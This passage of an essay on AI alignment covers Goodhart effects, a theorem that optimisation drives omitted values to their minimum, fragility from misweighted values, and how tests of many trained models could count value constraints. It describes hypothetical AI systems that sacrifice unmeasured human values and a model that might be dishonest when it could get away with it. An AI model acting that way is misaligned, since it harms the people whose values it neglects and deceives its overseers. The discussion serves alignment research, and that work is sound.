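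How well choosing by a proxy works depends on the extreme cases. Suppose a proxy and true value both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8. Among the 1% of options with the highest proxy scores, the correlation is only 0.38. But their true value still averages 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by the proxy is very worthwhile. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers proxies whose extreme errors are more common than extreme amounts of true value. The correlation among the top options then approaches zero, and further optimisation becomes useless. If extreme errors are more common still, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

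Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a different mechanism, in which values compete for limited resources. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. An AI maximises a goal that includes only some of them, and any resources it takes from one attribute can go to another. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its goal.

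Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal, because the other two are hard to measure. With an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the optimisation could go like this:

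| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's goal | What people care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Over the first half of the process, the system's goal and total value rise together, so an observer would find a perfect positive correlation. In the second half they move in opposite directions. The final loss is modest because well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. If pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

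Factor scores have a similar weakness because they are weighted sums. Universalism, for example, combines the protection of nature, justice and tolerance. If a unit of effort could raise the protection of nature by three points, or either of the others by one point, an AI that maximised the average of the three would put all its effort into protecting nature. People who care about one of the three tend to care about the others, but this correlation gives the AI no reason to promote them together.

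The result assumes that the AI can trade each attribute against the others. Some values can't be separated in this way, which helps the optimist's case. Clean air for children and clean air for adults might be two items on a questionnaire, but no AI could easily provide one without the other in the same city. Two values count as separate constraints in this model only if the AI can raise one at the other's expense. Whether it can depends on physics, technology and the AI's abilities, so we can't determine it from a factor analysis or a long list of values.

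The effective number of constraints therefore also depends on how strongly the system optimises, since a stronger system may be able to separate values that a weaker one cannot. The strength of optimisation matters most when the AI's goals are already close to human ones. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips would neglect people even if it optimised weakly. A system with slightly mistaken ideas of honesty and helpfulness might behave well in nearly every ordinary situation and go badly wrong only when it searches through extreme options.

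Several researchers therefore look for ways to limit the optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people gain if the AI leaves unchanged the attributes its goal omits or, under further conditions, if they can keep updating its goal as the world changes. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal with very little information about human preferences can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises weakly enough. With such limits, an AI might safely pursue a goal based on a few broad factors, even if maximising that goal would be disastrous.

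### The right values in the wrong proportions

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also examines when maximising a simplified measure is harmful. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that leave attributes out entirely. An AI's goal could respond to everything people care about, but in a simpler way.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their AI cares about every attribute that people care about and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off differently. They illustrate the problem with a restaurant whose AI values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the AI puts too much weight on the number of meals, it could serve as many as possible using ingredients so cheap that nobody enjoys the food.

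Their theorem shows that for any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some goal that includes all the right attributes leads the AI there. If people would find even one of these states terrible, then some goal that omits none of their values leads to it.

The size of the loss depends on the available options. Suppose people value freedom twice as much as security, and the AI has the weights reversed:

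people: 2 × freedom + security
AI: freedom + 2 × security

If the squares of the two amounts can add up to at most 1, each extra bit of security means giving up more of the other good, so the AI chooses a mixture, and people get 80% of the best result they could have had. If instead the amounts can add up to at most 1, the AI chooses security alone, and people get 50%. Smaller errors do less damage in the first case. With weights of 1.5 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, people would lose less than 1%.

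A single axis can impose at least two constraints, because an axis with opposite ends usually describes a trade-off. One of the two axes in Schwartz's circle runs from openness to conservation, but hardly anyone wants a world with no freedom or a world with no security. An AI would have to provide enough of both and find a tolerable balance between them, and people disagree about that balance. Knowing that there are two axes doesn't help determine the right balance on either.

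Cross and colleagues also consider an AI whose training guarantees that its goal closely matches human values on all but a tiny share of possible states. However small that share is, they can construct a goal that meets this guarantee and still leads to the worst possible state. They keep the human values nearly intact and add a narrow spike, so that the AI rates the worst state as the best.

They admit that this goal is not natural. They show that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They note that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which would probably make such spikes rare. But a formal measure of simplicity can make any particular goal look likely or unlikely, depending on the reference language used to describe it, so they do not quantify the risk.

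### Testing goals instead of people

None of these objections shows that the number of constraints is high. The effective number could be close to one if training passes on human values as a package, even if the package contains hundreds of separate values. But it could be well above the handful of factors in a typical survey if training often gets most of the package right and misses a few values.

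Researchers could try to measure the effective number of constraints using trained models instead of survey respondents. They would train many models with different data and methods, test each one on a list of requirements, and count how many meet them all. Suppose 1,000 models take 19 tests, and a tenth of them pass each test. If 38 models pass every test, the effective number is 1.4. If none do, the true share is probably below 0.3%, which would put the effective number at 2.5 or more. The experiment could not then distinguish 3 from 19. Researchers would need about a million models to measure a value of 5 with any confidence.

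Researchers would also need to test more than ordinary behaviour. A model that is kind and honest in everyday conversation could pass tests of both without ever having to choose between them. To find out whether kindness and honesty are separate constraints, researchers would have to put the model in situations where being dishonest makes it appear kinder and where it could get away with it.
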